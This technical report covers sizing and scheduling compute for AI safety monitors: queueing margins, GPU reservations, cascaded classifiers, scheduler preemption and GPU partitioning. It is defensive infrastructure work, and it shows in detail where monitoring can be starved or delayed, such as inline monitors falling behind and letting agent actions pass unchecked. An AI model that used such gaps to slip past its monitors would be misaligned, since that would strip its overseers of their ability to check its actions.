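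The right margin depends on what a delay costs. The Technion notes give a formula for choosing β from the cost of keeping one request waiting for an hour, divided by the cost of one server for an hour. A ratio of 20 gives a β of about 2, and a ratio of 1,000 gives about 3.5. For a load of 1,000, that increases the number of servers from 1,063 to 1,109. So at this load, a company that decides late verdicts are fifty times as harmful as it had thought needs only 4% more servers.

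Leaving too little spare capacity is dangerous. In another of the notes' examples, 901 servers carry a load of 900, and jobs last six minutes on average. About 96% of jobs have to wait, and the mean wait is almost as long as the average job. With only 900 servers, the queue would grow without limit.

### When monitors peak together

Square-root staffing works because when requests are independent, some users are quiet while others are busy, so fluctuations in demand partly cancel out. Monitors get much less of this benefit because their load rises with the work they watch. A new model or a common deadline can make every research group busy in the same week, and a flaw in a shared training environment can trigger flags across many runs at once.

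Suppose that ten groups each put an average load of 100 on their monitors, with a load of 130 for a tenth of the time and about 97 otherwise. Ten separate pools, each big enough for its own peak with two units of margin, need 153 servers each, or 1,530 in all. If the groups take turns, so that exactly one is at its peak at any moment, the total load stays at 1,000 and a shared pool needs only 1,063 servers, a saving of 467. If all ten peak together, the total load reaches 1,300 and the shared pool needs 1,372 servers. This reduces the saving by about two-thirds, to 158, even though no single group's demand has changed.

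The reserve needed for shared peaks grows in proportion to load. A shared swing of 10% requires 100 extra servers at a load of 1,000 and 1,000 extra at a load of 10,000. Over the same range, the margin for random variation, set at twice the square root of the load, grows only from 63 servers to 200. A developer with a very large fleet can therefore almost ignore random variation, but it still has to reserve enough servers to cover shared peaks in full.

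The size of those peaks is also hard to predict. *Staffing Large Service Systems Under Arrival-rate Uncertainty* (2013) discusses models in which the planner does not know the arrival rate. Some require the service to meet its target on average over the possible rates, and others require it to do so with high probability. The high-probability requirement suits a monitor better, because fast verdicts in a quiet week don't speed up the review of transcripts that arrive on a busy afternoon.

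### Sizing a reservation for 10,000 GPUs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. If a fleet of 10,000 GPUs is fully used for the two together, and the monitored work occupies x GPUs, then x + 0.2x = 10,000. The monitored work therefore gets about 8,333 GPUs and the monitors get 1,667.

This split has no slack, because the monitors would run at a load of exactly 1, where waits grow without limit. With two units of random margin, and each GPU treated as one server, the monitors need 1,734 GPUs for an average load of 1,653, which leaves 8,266 for the monitored work. The margin takes 67 GPUs from the monitored work, less than 1%. If each copy of the monitor runs across eight GPUs, there are fewer, larger servers, and the margin rises from 81 GPUs to about 230, still a small part of the fleet.

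An increase in the overhead itself would require much more extra capacity. If it rose to 40%, as in the earlier example of a training run going wrong, the same 8,266 GPUs of activity would need 3,306 GPUs of monitoring, 1,572 more than the reservation provides. After 33 minutes of this shortfall, a newly arrived transcript would wait half an hour. The next table shows what planning for such hours would require, leaving out the small margin for random variation.

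| Overhead planned for | GPUs for monitored work | GPUs reserved for monitors | Reserved GPUs idle when the overhead is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8,333 | 1,667 | 0 |
| 30% | 7,692 | 2,308 | 769 |
| 40% | 7,143 | 2,857 | 1,429 |

Planning for 40% takes 1,190 GPUs, or 14%, away from the monitored work and leaves half of the reservation idle in normal hours. Whether a generous reservation is practical therefore depends mostly on what the company does with the idle half.

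### Hard reservations, lent reservations and priority alone

Under a hard reservation, the operator leaves GPUs idle when the monitor isn't using them. Under a lendable reservation, other jobs can use those GPUs until the monitor needs them. With priority alone, the operator reserves no GPUs, and the monitor takes what it needs from lower-priority jobs. The table compares these arrangements for the reservation of 2,857 GPUs, half of which the monitor normally uses.

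| Arrangement | GPUs idle in normal hours | Time until the monitor gets more GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hard reservation | About 1,429 | None |
| Reservation lent out while idle | A buffer, from dozens to hundreds | Seconds to minutes, to stop the borrower and start the monitor |
| Priority with preemption | Close to none | The same, if enough lower-ranked jobs are running |
| Priority without preemption | Close to none | Until running jobs end, which may take hours or days |

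Lending reserved GPUs and relying on preemptive priority usually work alike, since both let the monitor take GPUs from another job. They differ when several important workloads need capacity at once. A reservation entitles the monitor to 2,857 GPUs even if a product launch has the same priority, whereas with priority alone the two have to compete.

The longer it takes to reclaim a GPU, the less of the reservation the operator can safely lend. Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's clusters, gives a rough idea of the delay. Its tasks typically took about 25 seconds to start, and installing software accounted for about 80% of that time (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015, *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg*). A monitor that has to load a large language model into GPU memory may well take longer.

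Until the reclaimed GPUs are ready, the monitor has to handle any growth in demand with GPUs already running its model, so the buffer has to be at least as large as the growth in load during the reclaim time. If the load on a monitor using 1,429 GPUs can grow by 10% a minute, a 25-second reclaim needs a buffer of about 60 GPUs, and the operator can lend out the other 1,369. A five-minute reclaim needs a buffer of about 714, so the operator can lend only half of the idle capacity. An after-the-fact monitor with a 30-minute limit can let a short backlog build up, so it needs a much smaller buffer.

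Lending also wastes some compute, because when the cluster stops a borrowing job, the job loses any work done since it last saved its progress. If jobs save every hour, each stop loses half an hour of work on average. If the monitor reclaims all 1,429 idle GPUs once a day, the borrowing jobs lose about 714 GPU-hours out of some 34,000, or 2%, so the operator still gets nearly all the benefit of lending. Reclaiming the GPUs every hour or two would remove much of that benefit.

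If the operator lends the GPUs to more monitored inference, the monitor's load goes up. Lending them to work that needs no monitoring avoids this, and safety research that can stop at short notice is an obvious candidate. But a safety team that runs mainly on borrowed GPUs will lose them during every incident, when it may most want to run experiments.

### Google's experiment with separate clusters

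Verma and colleagues measured how many more machines Google would need if it ran production work separately from other work. Production work was mostly services that had to stay up, such as search and email, while the rest was mostly batch jobs that could wait. Nearly all the machines in Google's shared clusters ran both kinds. The researchers took records of the real workloads of 15 clusters from one afternoon in October 2014. To find the smallest number of machines each workload would fit on, they used a simulator to remove machines at random until the jobs no longer fitted, and repeated this 11 times for each cluster. They then did the same with production and other work in separate clusters.

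Separating production jobs from other work required 20 to 30% more machines in the median cluster. This is because production jobs, like the monitor with its half-idle reservation, reserve capacity for rare peaks and leave much of it unused most of the time. Borg runs other work on this unused capacity, and about 20% of the workload in a typical cluster ran this way. Giving each of the largest users a private cluster would have required 20 to 150% more machines.

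Programs sharing a machine could still slow each other down enough to cancel the savings from sharing. To check this, Verma and colleagues compared the number of processor cycles programs needed per instruction. On average, programs ran about 3% slower in shared clusters than in dedicated ones. But the two kinds of cluster ran different programs, so they also compared Borg's own software, which runs on every machine. It ran 1.19 times as fast in the dedicated clusters. They concluded that sharing saved machines even with this larger slowdown.

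The result is good evidence that hard separation requires substantial extra capacity, but the 20 to 30% figure does not apply directly to monitors. The experiment packed jobs onto ordinary processors at a single moment, without tracking demand over time. An operator can slow a job on an ordinary processor and lend the freed capacity to other jobs within seconds, while a language model holds its GPU memory for as long as it stays loaded. Production work also held about 70% of the processor capacity that Google allocated in a representative cluster, a much larger share than a monitor would have. The 3% slowdown is an average, so it is weak evidence about tail latency.

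These tradeoffs favour a mixture of hard reservation, lending and preemption. A hard reservation makes sense for the ordinary load of inline monitors plus their buffer, since those GPUs are busy nearly all the time. The operator can lend out the extra capacity held for peaks, as long as it has timed how quickly it can get the GPUs back. If an incident requires more capacity than any sensible reservation would provide, the monitor needs priority over the rest of the fleet, including the ability to preempt other jobs.

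### Cheaper monitors

A company can also shrink the reservation by using a monitor that needs less compute. The best-documented example is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, models that screen a chatbot's conversations for dangerous requests and answers. They are trained from a written list of what to allow and what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7% to the inference cost of the model it protected. Anthropic had already reduced the overhead by building the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet it had used before. It estimated the overhead from token counts and list prices for 1,000 sampled conversations, so the figure is only a rough guide to GPU use. If the same ratio applied to GPUs, the classifiers would need about 1,916 of the 10,000.

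The later system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) first screens every exchange using little compute, then sends only suspicious ones to a second classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic reports that its computing overhead is about one-fortieth that of a single classifier that reads every exchange in full, and about one-eighth that of an earlier two-stage design. Both comparisons are with other systems in the same paper, so dividing the 2025 figure of 23.7% by 40 would not give the later system's overhead.

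If the single classifier uses 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, the earlier two-stage design would use 4% and the final one 0.5%. On the fleet of 10,000 GPUs, the reservation would fall from 1,667 GPUs to 385 and then to 50. Anthropic found that the final system was the most robust of those it compared and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so the saving did not come from weaker screening.

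Google has taken a similar approach. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes cascades that start with a probe, which is a small classifier like those in OpenAI's first stage. A language model examines only the cases where the probe's result is ambiguous.

A cascade still needs spare capacity for the hours when it escalates more cases than usual. Suppose the first stage uses 0.1% as much compute as the inference it monitors, and the second would use 20% if it read everything. When 2% of exchanges reach the second stage, the total overhead is 0.5% and monitoring needs 50 GPUs. If an attack or a faulty training run pushes that share to 20%, the overhead rises to 4.1% and monitoring needs 394 GPUs. That is about eight times the normal load, but less than a quarter of the 1,667 GPUs that the single classifier would use all the time. The company could therefore hold all 394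 as a hard reservation, which would leave about 3% of the fleet idle at normal load.

Screening conversations for a defined set of dangerous topics is a narrower task than following an agent through hours of tool use. OpenAI's monitoring also already works in stages, so the company may not be able to cut its 20% by nearly as much.

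## Quotas, priorities and preemption in cluster schedulers

A company enforces a reservation through its cluster scheduler, the program that decides which jobs run, when and on which machines. Google uses Borg. Many other companies use Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs software in pods (small groups of containers that share a machine). They often add Kueue, which holds each job back until its team has quota for it. Slurm, maintained by SchedMD, comes from supercomputing and is common on research clusters.

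The differences are easiest to see by following one job. Suppose a monitor has flagged a model in training, and the safety team wants to evaluate it immediately. The evaluation needs eight servers with eight GPUs each. Each server loads its own 140-gigabyte copy of the model, which has 70 billion two-byte weights. The cluster is full when the request arrives.

### Admission against quota

A quota is the amount of capacity that a team's jobs may claim at one time. Borg, Google's cluster manager, checks quota when a user submits a job and rejects any job that exceeds it. Verma and colleagues explain that each quota applies at a stated priority, usually for some months. Google limits production quota to what a cluster's machines can supply, so a production job within its quota should run unless the free capacity is too scattered or the job's machine requirements are too restrictive. Every user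 has unlimited quota at the lowest priority, but Borg may admit these jobs and then leave them waiting.

Borg users can also reserve resources on particular machines through an "alloc". This is a hard reservation, so the resources stay assigned even when nothing is using them, and capacity can sit idle.

Kueue gives each team's queue a nominal quota and lets queues in the same group, called a cohort, borrow what the others aren't using. Suppose the safety queue has a nominal quota of 64 GPUs and the research queue has 448. In a week when the safety team is running nothing, research borrows the 64 and runs jobs on all 512. If the safety team then submits an evaluation that needs 64 GPUs, it is within the team's quota, but research jobs are still using those GPUs.

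Kueue's reclaimWithinCohort setting determines whether the safety queue can stop running jobs to take back capacity it has lent. According to Kueue's *Cluster Queue*, the default is "Never", so Kueue doesn't stop the borrowers. The safety queue goes ahead of any new research jobs, but the evaluation still has to wait for running ones to finish, which could take days. With "LowerPriority", the evaluation can displace borrowers that rank below it, and with "Any" it can displace borrowers of any rank.

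A later version of Kueue's *Cluster Queue* describes a lending limit, which caps how much of a queue's unused quota others may borrow. A limit of zero creates a hard reservation. A limit of 48 would reserve 16 GPUs for the safety team and let others borrow the rest when they are unused. *Preemptible TrainJobs with Kueue, Checkpointing, and Inference Coexistence*, a walk-through from the software vendor Alauda, sets up a similar arrangement in which a training job borrows GPU quota from an inference service and loses it when the service needs it back.

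In Slurm, an administrator can create an advance reservation that names the machines, the start time, the duration and the people allowed to use them. Slurm then avoids starting any other job on those machines if the job's time limit would run into the reservation. This works well for a scheduled pre-release evaluation but less well for an incident, because nobody knows the date in advance and the operator would have to keep the reservation open permanently.

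### Ranking the job

Borg's priority bands are, from highest to lowest, monitoring, production, batch and best effort. The monitoring band predates AI monitors and presumably serves programs that track the health of Google's machines and services, but the reason for giving it top priority also applies to AI monitors. If the programs being watched could preempt the program watching them, operators would lose sight of the system when it was busiest.

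Borg scans its queue from high to low priority. Within each priority, it alternates between users so that one user's large job doesn't block everyone else.

Kueue orders jobs by priority and then by age. By default, newer jobs that fit can start before an older job that doesn't. This keeps GPUs busy, but it can hold up an evaluation that needs 64 at once. If GPUs come free eight at a time, smaller jobs in the same queue can keep taking them, and 64 may never be free together. Kueue's strict ordering makes the newer jobs wait, so some GPUs sit idle until enough are free for the evaluation.

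A job's priority in Kueue is independent of the priority of its pods, which the Kubernetes scheduler uses. If an operator raises only the Kueue priority, the evaluation may be admitted first, but its pods may still have no special protection from other pods on the cluster.

Slurm calculates a job's priority from several factors, which on Meta's research clusters include the project's allocation and the job's age (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*). An operator can also divide a cluster into partitions with different priority tiers. Slurm considers every job in the highest tier before any in the next, whatever their individual priorities, so a separate high-tier partition is a simple way to put urgent safety work first.

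### Finding GPUs that fit together

Most large AI jobs need all their GPUs at the same time. If two 64-GPU jobs each hold 32 GPUs while waiting for 32 more, neither can start. Gang scheduling prevents this by starting all of a job's parts together or none of them.

Kubernetes originally placed pods one at a time, and its built-in gang scheduling only reached beta in version 1.37 (Kubernetes, 2026). The same release lets users specify a job's layout at several levels, such as one data-centre zone for the whole job and a single rack for each of its parts, but this feature is still at the earlier alpha stage.

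Requesting a particular GPU layout doesn't reserve it, and the layout can greatly affect how fast a job runs. According to a talk on *HiveD*, a scheduler developed largely at Microsoft, the same job ran 40% slower when its GPUs were on different switches inside a server, and five times slower when they were in different servers. All of these placements use the same amount of quota.

A team can therefore hold its full quota and still be worse off than if it had never shared its machines. Suppose a safety team and three other teams each contribute one eight-GPU server to a common cluster. The other three teams run small jobs that fill their combined quota of 24 GPUs without exceeding it, and the scheduler happens to spread these jobs so that they occupy six GPUs on each server. The eight free GPUs equal the safety team's quota, but there are only two on each server. An evaluation that needs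 eight GPUs in one server has to wait, although it would have started at once if the team had kept its server to itself.

In *HiveD*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2020) found this problem in real clusters shared by many teams. Using a real deployment and simulations driven by records of actual jobs, they showed that it occurred with three leading deep-learning schedulers and added up to 1,000 minutes (almost 17 hours) of waiting. That is the worst case they report, and a typical job would have been delayed less.

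HiveD fixes this by letting teams reserve how their GPUs are grouped as well as how many they get. Each team gets a virtual private cluster made of cells, where a cell might be a single GPU, a group of GPUs on one switch, a whole server or a rack. The safety team in the example would reserve one server-sized cell. HiveD assigns a physical server to that cell only when the team needs it, so the team isn't tied to a machine that may be faulty or busy.

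To keep this promise, HiveD splits a larger cell only when a team requests a small cell and none of that size is free. It rejoins the pieces once they are all free again. In the example, the other three teams' small jobs would stay inside three servers, and the fourth server would remain whole.

Each team can keep using its preferred scheduler inside its virtual cluster. Zhao and colleagues tested all three schedulers this way and found that the extra waiting disappeared. Low-priority jobs can use idle cells in the meantime, so the safety team's server doesn't have to sit empty. But a team benefits little if it reserves the wrong cell shapes. Eight single-GPU cells, for example, wouldn't guarantee the evaluation eight GPUs on one server.

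### Choosing which jobs to stop

Since the cluster is full, the evaluation can start promptly only if the scheduler stops something else. The rules for choosing victims differ.

| Scheduler | Jobs it may stop for the evaluation | Jobs it stops first |
|---|---|---|
| Borg | Lower-priority ones, except that production work cannot displace production work | Those with the lowest priority |
| Kueue | Lower-priority jobs in the same queue, and jobs in queues that have borrowed | Borrowers, then the lowest priority, then the newest |
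| Kubernetes 1.37, for groups of pods | Lower-priority pods and groups | The lowest priority, then single pods, then smaller groups |
| Slurm | Jobs in a lower tier or service class | Depends on configuration, for example the lowest tier and then smaller jobs |

Borg's exception exists to prevent cascades, in which one job displaces a slightly less important one, which displaces another, and so on. It also means that a safety team's evaluation with production priority can't take machines from a product launch, though work in the higher monitoring band could.

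Kueue's *Preemption* explains that, in the standard scheme, jobs from other queues can displace a team's work only if that team's queue is over its nominal quota. The safety team can therefore recover GPUs it has lent, and other teams cannot take the ones it is using within its own quota. This protection covers only the team's quota of 64 GPUs. If an incident pushes the team to 100, the extra 36 are borrowed and another queue may reclaim them. An experimental feature lets operators define further triggers for preemption, such as a lack of GPUs in the right layout, which begins to address the problem described in HiveD.

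Stopping jobs can free far more capacity than the evaluation needs. If the lowest-priority borrower is one training run on 256 GPUs, the scheduler has to stop the whole run to free 64. Slurm makes a second pass through the jobs it could stop to limit this. SchedMD's *Preemption* gives the example of a job that needs eight servers when the candidates occupy two, four and eight. If Slurm went strictly up the list, it would stop all three. The second pass considers the eight-server job first and stops only that one. This means a higher-ranked job may be stopped while lower-ranked ones keep running.

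To place a group of pods quickly, the Kubernetes scheduler may stop more jobs than necessary. It finds one placement as if every job it could preempt were gone, then keeps the jobs that don't get in the way of that placement. Kubernetes' *Workload-Aware Preemption* acknowledges that another placement might have displaced fewer jobs, and notes that workload-aware preemption is off by default.

A more serious gap in version 1.36 let an urgent single pod displace one pod from a group, even when the group's owner had asked for all-or-nothing treatment. A training job that loses one of its 32 pods usually can't continue, so the other 31 would hold their GPUs and do nothing. Version 1.37 fixed this.

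Small jobs tend to fare worst under these rules, and safety evaluations are often small. On Meta's clusters, over 40% of jobs used a single GPU, for development or for evaluating models, and small jobs generally had the lowest priority. Unless an operator ranks evaluations separately, the scheduler will treat many of them as the first jobs to stop.

### From the eviction notice to the first result

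A scheduler normally warns a job before stopping it so that the job can save its progress. In Kubernetes, this grace period is 30 seconds by default, according to DevOpsCube's *Kubernetes Pod Priority, PriorityClass, and Preemption Explained*. The evaluation then has to load its model. Loading 140 gigabytes at 2 gigabytes per second takes 70 seconds, so 100 seconds pass before any work begins.

| Situation when the request arrives | Wait for GPUs | Loading | Total |
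|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs reserved, model already loaded | None | None | None |
| GPUs reserved and idle, model not loaded | None | 70 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Another job uses its full grace period | 30 seconds | 70 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Other jobs have just begun two protected hours | 2 hours | 70 seconds | About 2 hours 1 minute |

A delay of 100 seconds adds about 1.4% to a two-hour evaluation, but it is too long for an inline monitor. If agents send the monitor 50 actions a second, 5,000 actions will be waiting, or will have gone ahead unchecked, before it reads the first. Reserving idle GPUs removes only 30 of the 100 seconds, so an inline monitor needs a buffer of GPUs that already have its model loaded.

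The last row of the table comes from Meta, where Slurm may not preempt a job until it has run for two hours. This lets even the least important jobs make some progress. But if every job it could preempt has just started, an urgent evaluation has to wait nearly two hours, which is nearly four times as long as OpenAI's 30-minute limits. An operator could avoid this wait for safety work by reserving a few servers for short jobs, or for jobs that give up the two-hour protection.

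Loading can also take longer than 70 seconds if storage is too slow. Eight servers loading their copies at once need 16 gigabytes per second from it. Kokolis and colleagues estimate that initialising a training job on Meta's clusters takes roughly 5 to 20 minutes, including loading its saved progress.

The scheduler may not give the freed machines to the job that triggered the preemption. In Kubernetes, if an even higher-priority pod arrives while the preempted pods are shutting down, the scheduler may give it the machine and try to place the original pod elsewhere. In Kueue, preemption signals the job's controller to start removing pods, but they may not stop immediately.

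Kubernetes operators can shorten the gap by setting the grace period of low-priority pods to zero or a few seconds. Slurm's grace period is already zero by default. Preempted jobs then lose any work they haven't saved. Borg tasks can request a warning before preemption, but they receive it only about 80% of the time, so a job that relies on the warning will sometimes fail to save its work.

Operators also need to check that preemption works as configured. In *Preemption not working in 20.11*, a message to a Slurm mailing list, Robbert (2021) recalled that preemption had failed at the Colorado School of Mines until staff set the grace period to zero, and that SchedMD never found the cause. In SchedMD's *Ticket 17597* (2023), staff at Stability AI believed they had to choose between giving stopped jobs a grace period and putting them back in the queue. SchedMD replied that its documentation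 had been wrong and that they could do both. These are isolated cases, but a safety team would want to find such a problem before an incident.

### Preemption cascades at Meta

Preemption can spread the effects of a hardware failure to jobs running on healthy machines. Kokolis and colleagues studied this on two Meta clusters with a combined 24,000 A100 GPUs, over 11 months and 4 million jobs. Large jobs there tend to have high priority, and they fail often because one faulty part can bring down the whole job. Jobs on 1,024 GPUs ran for an average of 7.9 hours between failures. When a large job fails, Slurm requeues it at the same priority, and it may displace hundreds of smaller jobs as it restarts.

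One 1,024-GPU job failed and returned to the queue 35 times. Its restarts caused 548 preemptions of other jobs, affecting more than 7,000 GPUs in total. If each preempted job lost half an hour of work, together they lost around 3,500 GPU-hours, in addition to what the large job itself lost.

On the larger cluster, these secondary preemptions accounted for an estimated 16% of the productive work lost to hardware failures. The estimate assumes that jobs save their progress every hour and so lose half an hour on average. It excludes the time displaced jobs spent back in the queue, which may be the greater harm for a safety team with a deadline. An evaluation that loses only 30 minutes of work could wait until the next day for another set of GPUs.

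Kokolis and colleagues studied general research clusters and did not separate safety work from other jobs, but their data show that a small job's risk of interruption depends on the reliability of unrelated jobs. An operator can reduce this risk by capping how often a failing job may displace others, or by keeping spare servers for restarts. Kubernetes can also give a pod high priority in the queue without letting it preempt other pods, which would suit a large run that can wait.

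Under some sharing rules, two jobs might also displace each other indefinitely. Kueue's *Fair Sharing* gives a proof that, under its scheme, this can't happen between two jobs in different queues.

### Priority inversion

High priority does little to help a job that depends on something with low priority. The best-known case is Mars Pathfinder, a NASA lander whose computer began resetting itself in July 1997, a few days after landing.

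The spacecraft's computer ran many tasks and always gave the processor to the highest-priority task that was ready. A low-priority task that collected weather data sometimes locked a shared resource, which kept other tasks out until it had finished. A high-priority task that managed the movement of data around the spacecraft needed the same lock and had to wait. The wait was normally brief, but medium-priority tasks that didn't need the lock could interrupt the weather task while it held it. As long as they ran, the weather task couldn't finish and the high-priority task had to keep waiting. When the high-priority task missed its deadline, a safety timer restarted the computer.

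Engineers reproduced the fault on a copy of the system on Earth. They fixed it by switching on priority inheritance, which temporarily gives the task holding a lock the priority of the most important task waiting for that lock. The weather task could then finish quickly and release the lock.

The same thing can happen to the urgent evaluation. Suppose it reads its test cases from a data service that runs as best-effort work. The scheduler starts the evaluation on 64 GPUs, and a medium-priority training job then displaces the data service. The evaluation holds its GPUs while it waits for data, and raising its priority doesn't help. Cluster schedulers generally can't apply priority inheritance here, because a job's request lists the GPUs and processors it needs but not the services it calls. People have to trace the dependencies and rank each service at least as high as the most important job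 that uses it. Google similarly runs the controllers of its data-processing jobs at a slightly higher priority than the workers they direct.

One Slurm setting can cause a form of priority inversion. It suspends low-priority jobs and resumes them later, but a suspended job keeps its memory and any software licences it holds. If the evaluation needs one of those licences, suspending the job that holds it doesn't help, so Slurm leaves that job running unless the operator has chosen to cancel or requeue displaced jobs and has turned on licence recovery. A suspended process also normally keeps its data in GPU memory, so the evaluation could get the GPUs but not have enough free memory for its 140 gigabytes.

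### When every team's work is urgent

Priority inflation happens when teams mark more and more of their work as urgent. They have a reason to, since a team that asks for a high priority gets its results sooner while other teams bear the delay. AMD, whose cluster software uses Kueue, says that if a medium-priority job arrives when the cluster is full of other medium-priority jobs, it waits in line and displaces nothing. So when every job has the top priority, the cluster serves them in order of arrival, as it would with no priorities.

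In the single-server example from the previous section, the monitor's load was 0.2, the background load was 0.6, and the monitor's mean wait with preemptive priority was 0.25 units. If half of the background work is given the same priority as the monitor, the load at that priority rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the monitor's mean wait rises to 1 unit. If all of it is, the mean wait is 4 units, 16 times as long as before, even though the monitor's own priority has not changed.

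Priority inflation is hard to measure because a scheduler records the rank a job claimed, not how urgent it was, but it is easier to limit. Google charges teams more for high-priority quota and grants no more production quota than its machines can supply. Many users still buy more than they need, as insurance against future shortages. Charging could also put safety teams at a disadvantage if product teams have larger budgets. A company that uses prices to ration high priority would need to fund its monitors' quota separately, or reserve the top rank for a short list of jobs that product and research teams can't add to.

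### Cloud capacity reservations

Many developers rent some or all of their GPUs from cloud providers, which sell their own reservations. Amazon's On-Demand Capacity Reservations, for example, hold a set number of servers of one type in one data-centre zone. The customer can start those servers at any time and pays for them whether or not they are running. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, holding the evaluation's 64 GPUs for a 30-day month would cost about $92,000. Amazon also sells Capacity Blocks, which reserve GPU servers for a fixed future period. They suit a planned evaluation, but the customer has to finish slightly early because Amazon begins shutting down the servers shortly before the period ends.

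Providers of these products promise access to a quantity of hardware, but not that a model will be loaded and ready, that the customer can get more servers in an emergency, or that a job will run at a particular speed. If a provider misses its uptime commitment, it usually credits the customer's bill, and that credit may be very small compared with the harm from a monitor that stopped working.

Cloud providers offer discounts to customers who commit to spending a certain amount over one or three years. Despite what the name may suggest, some of these commitments lower the price without reserving any machines, so a company with a three-year commitment could still find no GPUs available on the day it needs them.

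Even a true capacity reservation protects a developer only from the provider's other customers. If the developer's training team can use the same account, it can fill the reserved servers before the safety team gets to them, so the developer still needs its own quotas and priorities.

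## Dividing one GPU between jobs

The reservations described so far cover whole GPUs, which is more than a small monitor needs. Nvidia's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* reports that lightweight models, including guardrail models that screen a larger model's inputs and outputs, often leave 90% or more of a GPU's computing power idle when run alone. An operator can use this idle capacity by running several jobs on the same GPU. Nvidia offers four main ways to do this, which differ in how much of the GPU they divide.

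### Time-slicing

With time-slicing, jobs take turns on the whole GPU. During its turn, a monitor can use every multiprocessor and all of the memory bandwidth. If it shares the GPU with one other job, it can run almost continuously while that job is idle, but gets about half of the time while that job is busy. A verdict that normally takes one second then takes about two, plus the time the GPU spends switching between jobs.

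Both jobs keep their data in GPU memory even when it isn't their turn to run, so if the other job starts using more memory, the monitor can run short.

In Kubernetes, an operator sets up time-slicing by advertising one GPU as several "replicas", which the scheduler assigns separately. Nvidia's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that replicas have no memory or fault isolation, and that a job that requests two may not get twice the share. A safety team whose quota is counted in replicas therefore can't tell how much compute it will get.

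### Multi-Process Service

Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run on the GPU at once, which avoids much of the switching. The operator can cap each program's memory and its share of the multiprocessors. But Nvidia warns that a fatal error in one program can spread to the others and may force the whole GPU to reset. If a monitor shares a GPU with an experimental job through MPS, a crash in the experiment can also crash the monitor.

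The cap on multiprocessors is also approximate. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing CUDA Locality Domains on Blackwell GPUs*, tested MPS on the B300, a newer data-centre GPU with 148 multiprocessors. With a cap of 50%, the driver reported 74 multiprocessors, but the program could use 88. It could also read memory at 6,253 gigabytes per second, compared with 6,947 without a cap. So a neighbouring job capped at half the multiprocessors could still take 90% of the read bandwidth, which is the resource a monitor needs most while it generates its verdict.

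MPS wastes little GPU capacity when one program has less work than another. Wang and colleagues capped two programs with unequal workloads at 50% each. The programs finished in 573 milliseconds, slightly faster than the 592 they took without MPS, because the busier program could use what the other left idle. An operator can also change the caps while programs are running.

### Green contexts

Green contexts, a feature of Nvidia's GPU programming software CUDA, restrict work to a chosen set of multiprocessors. On the H100 and later GPUs, a set has at least eight multiprocessors and grows in steps of eight, so a developer could give a small monitor 24 of the H100's 132. The split is exact, unlike the MPS cap. Changing the split requires setting up new contexts, and if the sets don't overlap, one job can't use another's idle multiprocessors.

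Memory capacity, bandwidth and cache all remain shared. An experiment by Wang and colleagues on the B300 shows how much this can slow a job. The B300 consists of two pieces of silicon, called dies, each with its own cache and connections to memory. They split a matrix multiplication of the kind language models use into two halves, and used green contexts to keep each half on its own die. Running alone, a half took 18.1 to 18.6 microseconds. Running both together took 28.4 microseconds, over 50% longer, although neither half could use the other's multiprocessors.

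The slowdown mostly disappeared when the researchers also put each half's data in the memory attached to its own die. The halves then took 21.1 microseconds when running together and about 20 when running alone. The researchers describe the original slowdown as consistent with interference but did not trace its exact cause.

### Software from other suppliers

Operators can also use software that sits between a program and Nvidia's driver. HAMi-core, an open-source example, intercepts a program's requests to the GPU, refuses memory beyond a set limit and slows down work that would exceed a compute quota. It runs on GPUs without hardware partitioning.

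VG and PS (2025), in *GPU-Virt-Bench*, tested HAMi-core and their own company's product, BUD-FCSP, on an A100.

| Measurement | HAMi-core | BUD-FCSP |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput lost to the software itself | 18.5% | 9.2% |
| Accuracy of the compute limit | 85.4% | 92.7% |
| Performance lost to an aggressive neighbour | 24.3% | 12.1% |
| Overall score against an ideal hardware partition | 72.0% | 85.2% |

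If a monitor loses 24.3% of its speed, a one-second verdict takes about 1.3 seconds.

The overall scores are weaker evidence than the individual measurements. VG and PS calculated the ideal from Nvidia's specifications and published benchmarks, without running a real hardware partition. They also gave an ordinary GPU with no partitioning software a score of 100%, although nothing on it separates one job from another. The score combines speed with isolation, so BUD-FCSP's 85.2% does not mean it provides 85.2% of a hardware partition's isolation. The tests also used synthetic workloads, and the authors had an interest in their own product's results.

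### Multi-Instance GPU

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU's hardware into up to seven instances, or slices. Each slice has its own multiprocessors, memory, part of the main cache and share of the memory bandwidth. MIG is available on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from the A100 generation onwards and on a few recent workstation cards.

Nvidia's *MIG User Guide* says each slice has isolated paths "through the entire memory system". These paths include separate cache banks, memory controllers and ports on the crossbar, the switch that connects multiprocessors to memory. Nvidia says a job therefore runs at a predictable speed even when its neighbours overload their own caches and memory. AWS's *Use multi-instance GPUs (MIG) with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* makes the stronger claim that work on one instance cannot affect work on another.

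The table compares the four mechanisms.

| | Time-slicing | MPS | Green contexts | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiprocessors | Jobs take turns | Approximate cap | Fixed set | Fixed set |
| Memory capacity | Shared | Shared, with optional caps | Shared | Divided |
| Memory bandwidth | All of it, in turns | Shared | Shared | Divided |
| Cache | Shared | Shared | Shared | Main cache divided, translation cache shared |
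| A neighbour's crash | No protection | Can spread | No added protection | Contained |
| Changing the division | Happens automatically | While jobs run | Needs new contexts | Needs the affected slices to be empty |
| Idle share | Others use it | Others use it | Usually wasted | Wasted |

Nvidia compared MIG with time-slicing on a voice assistant. In both set-ups, one A100 ran the assistant's language model, while the speech-recognition and speech-synthesis models shared a second A100 through either MIG or time-slicing. The system handled about 1.00 requests per second per GPU with MIG, compared with 0.76 under time-slicing. But the speech-synthesis step took longer on average under MIG, at 168.2 milliseconds against 144.7, probably because a time-sliced job can use the whole GPU when the other job is idle.

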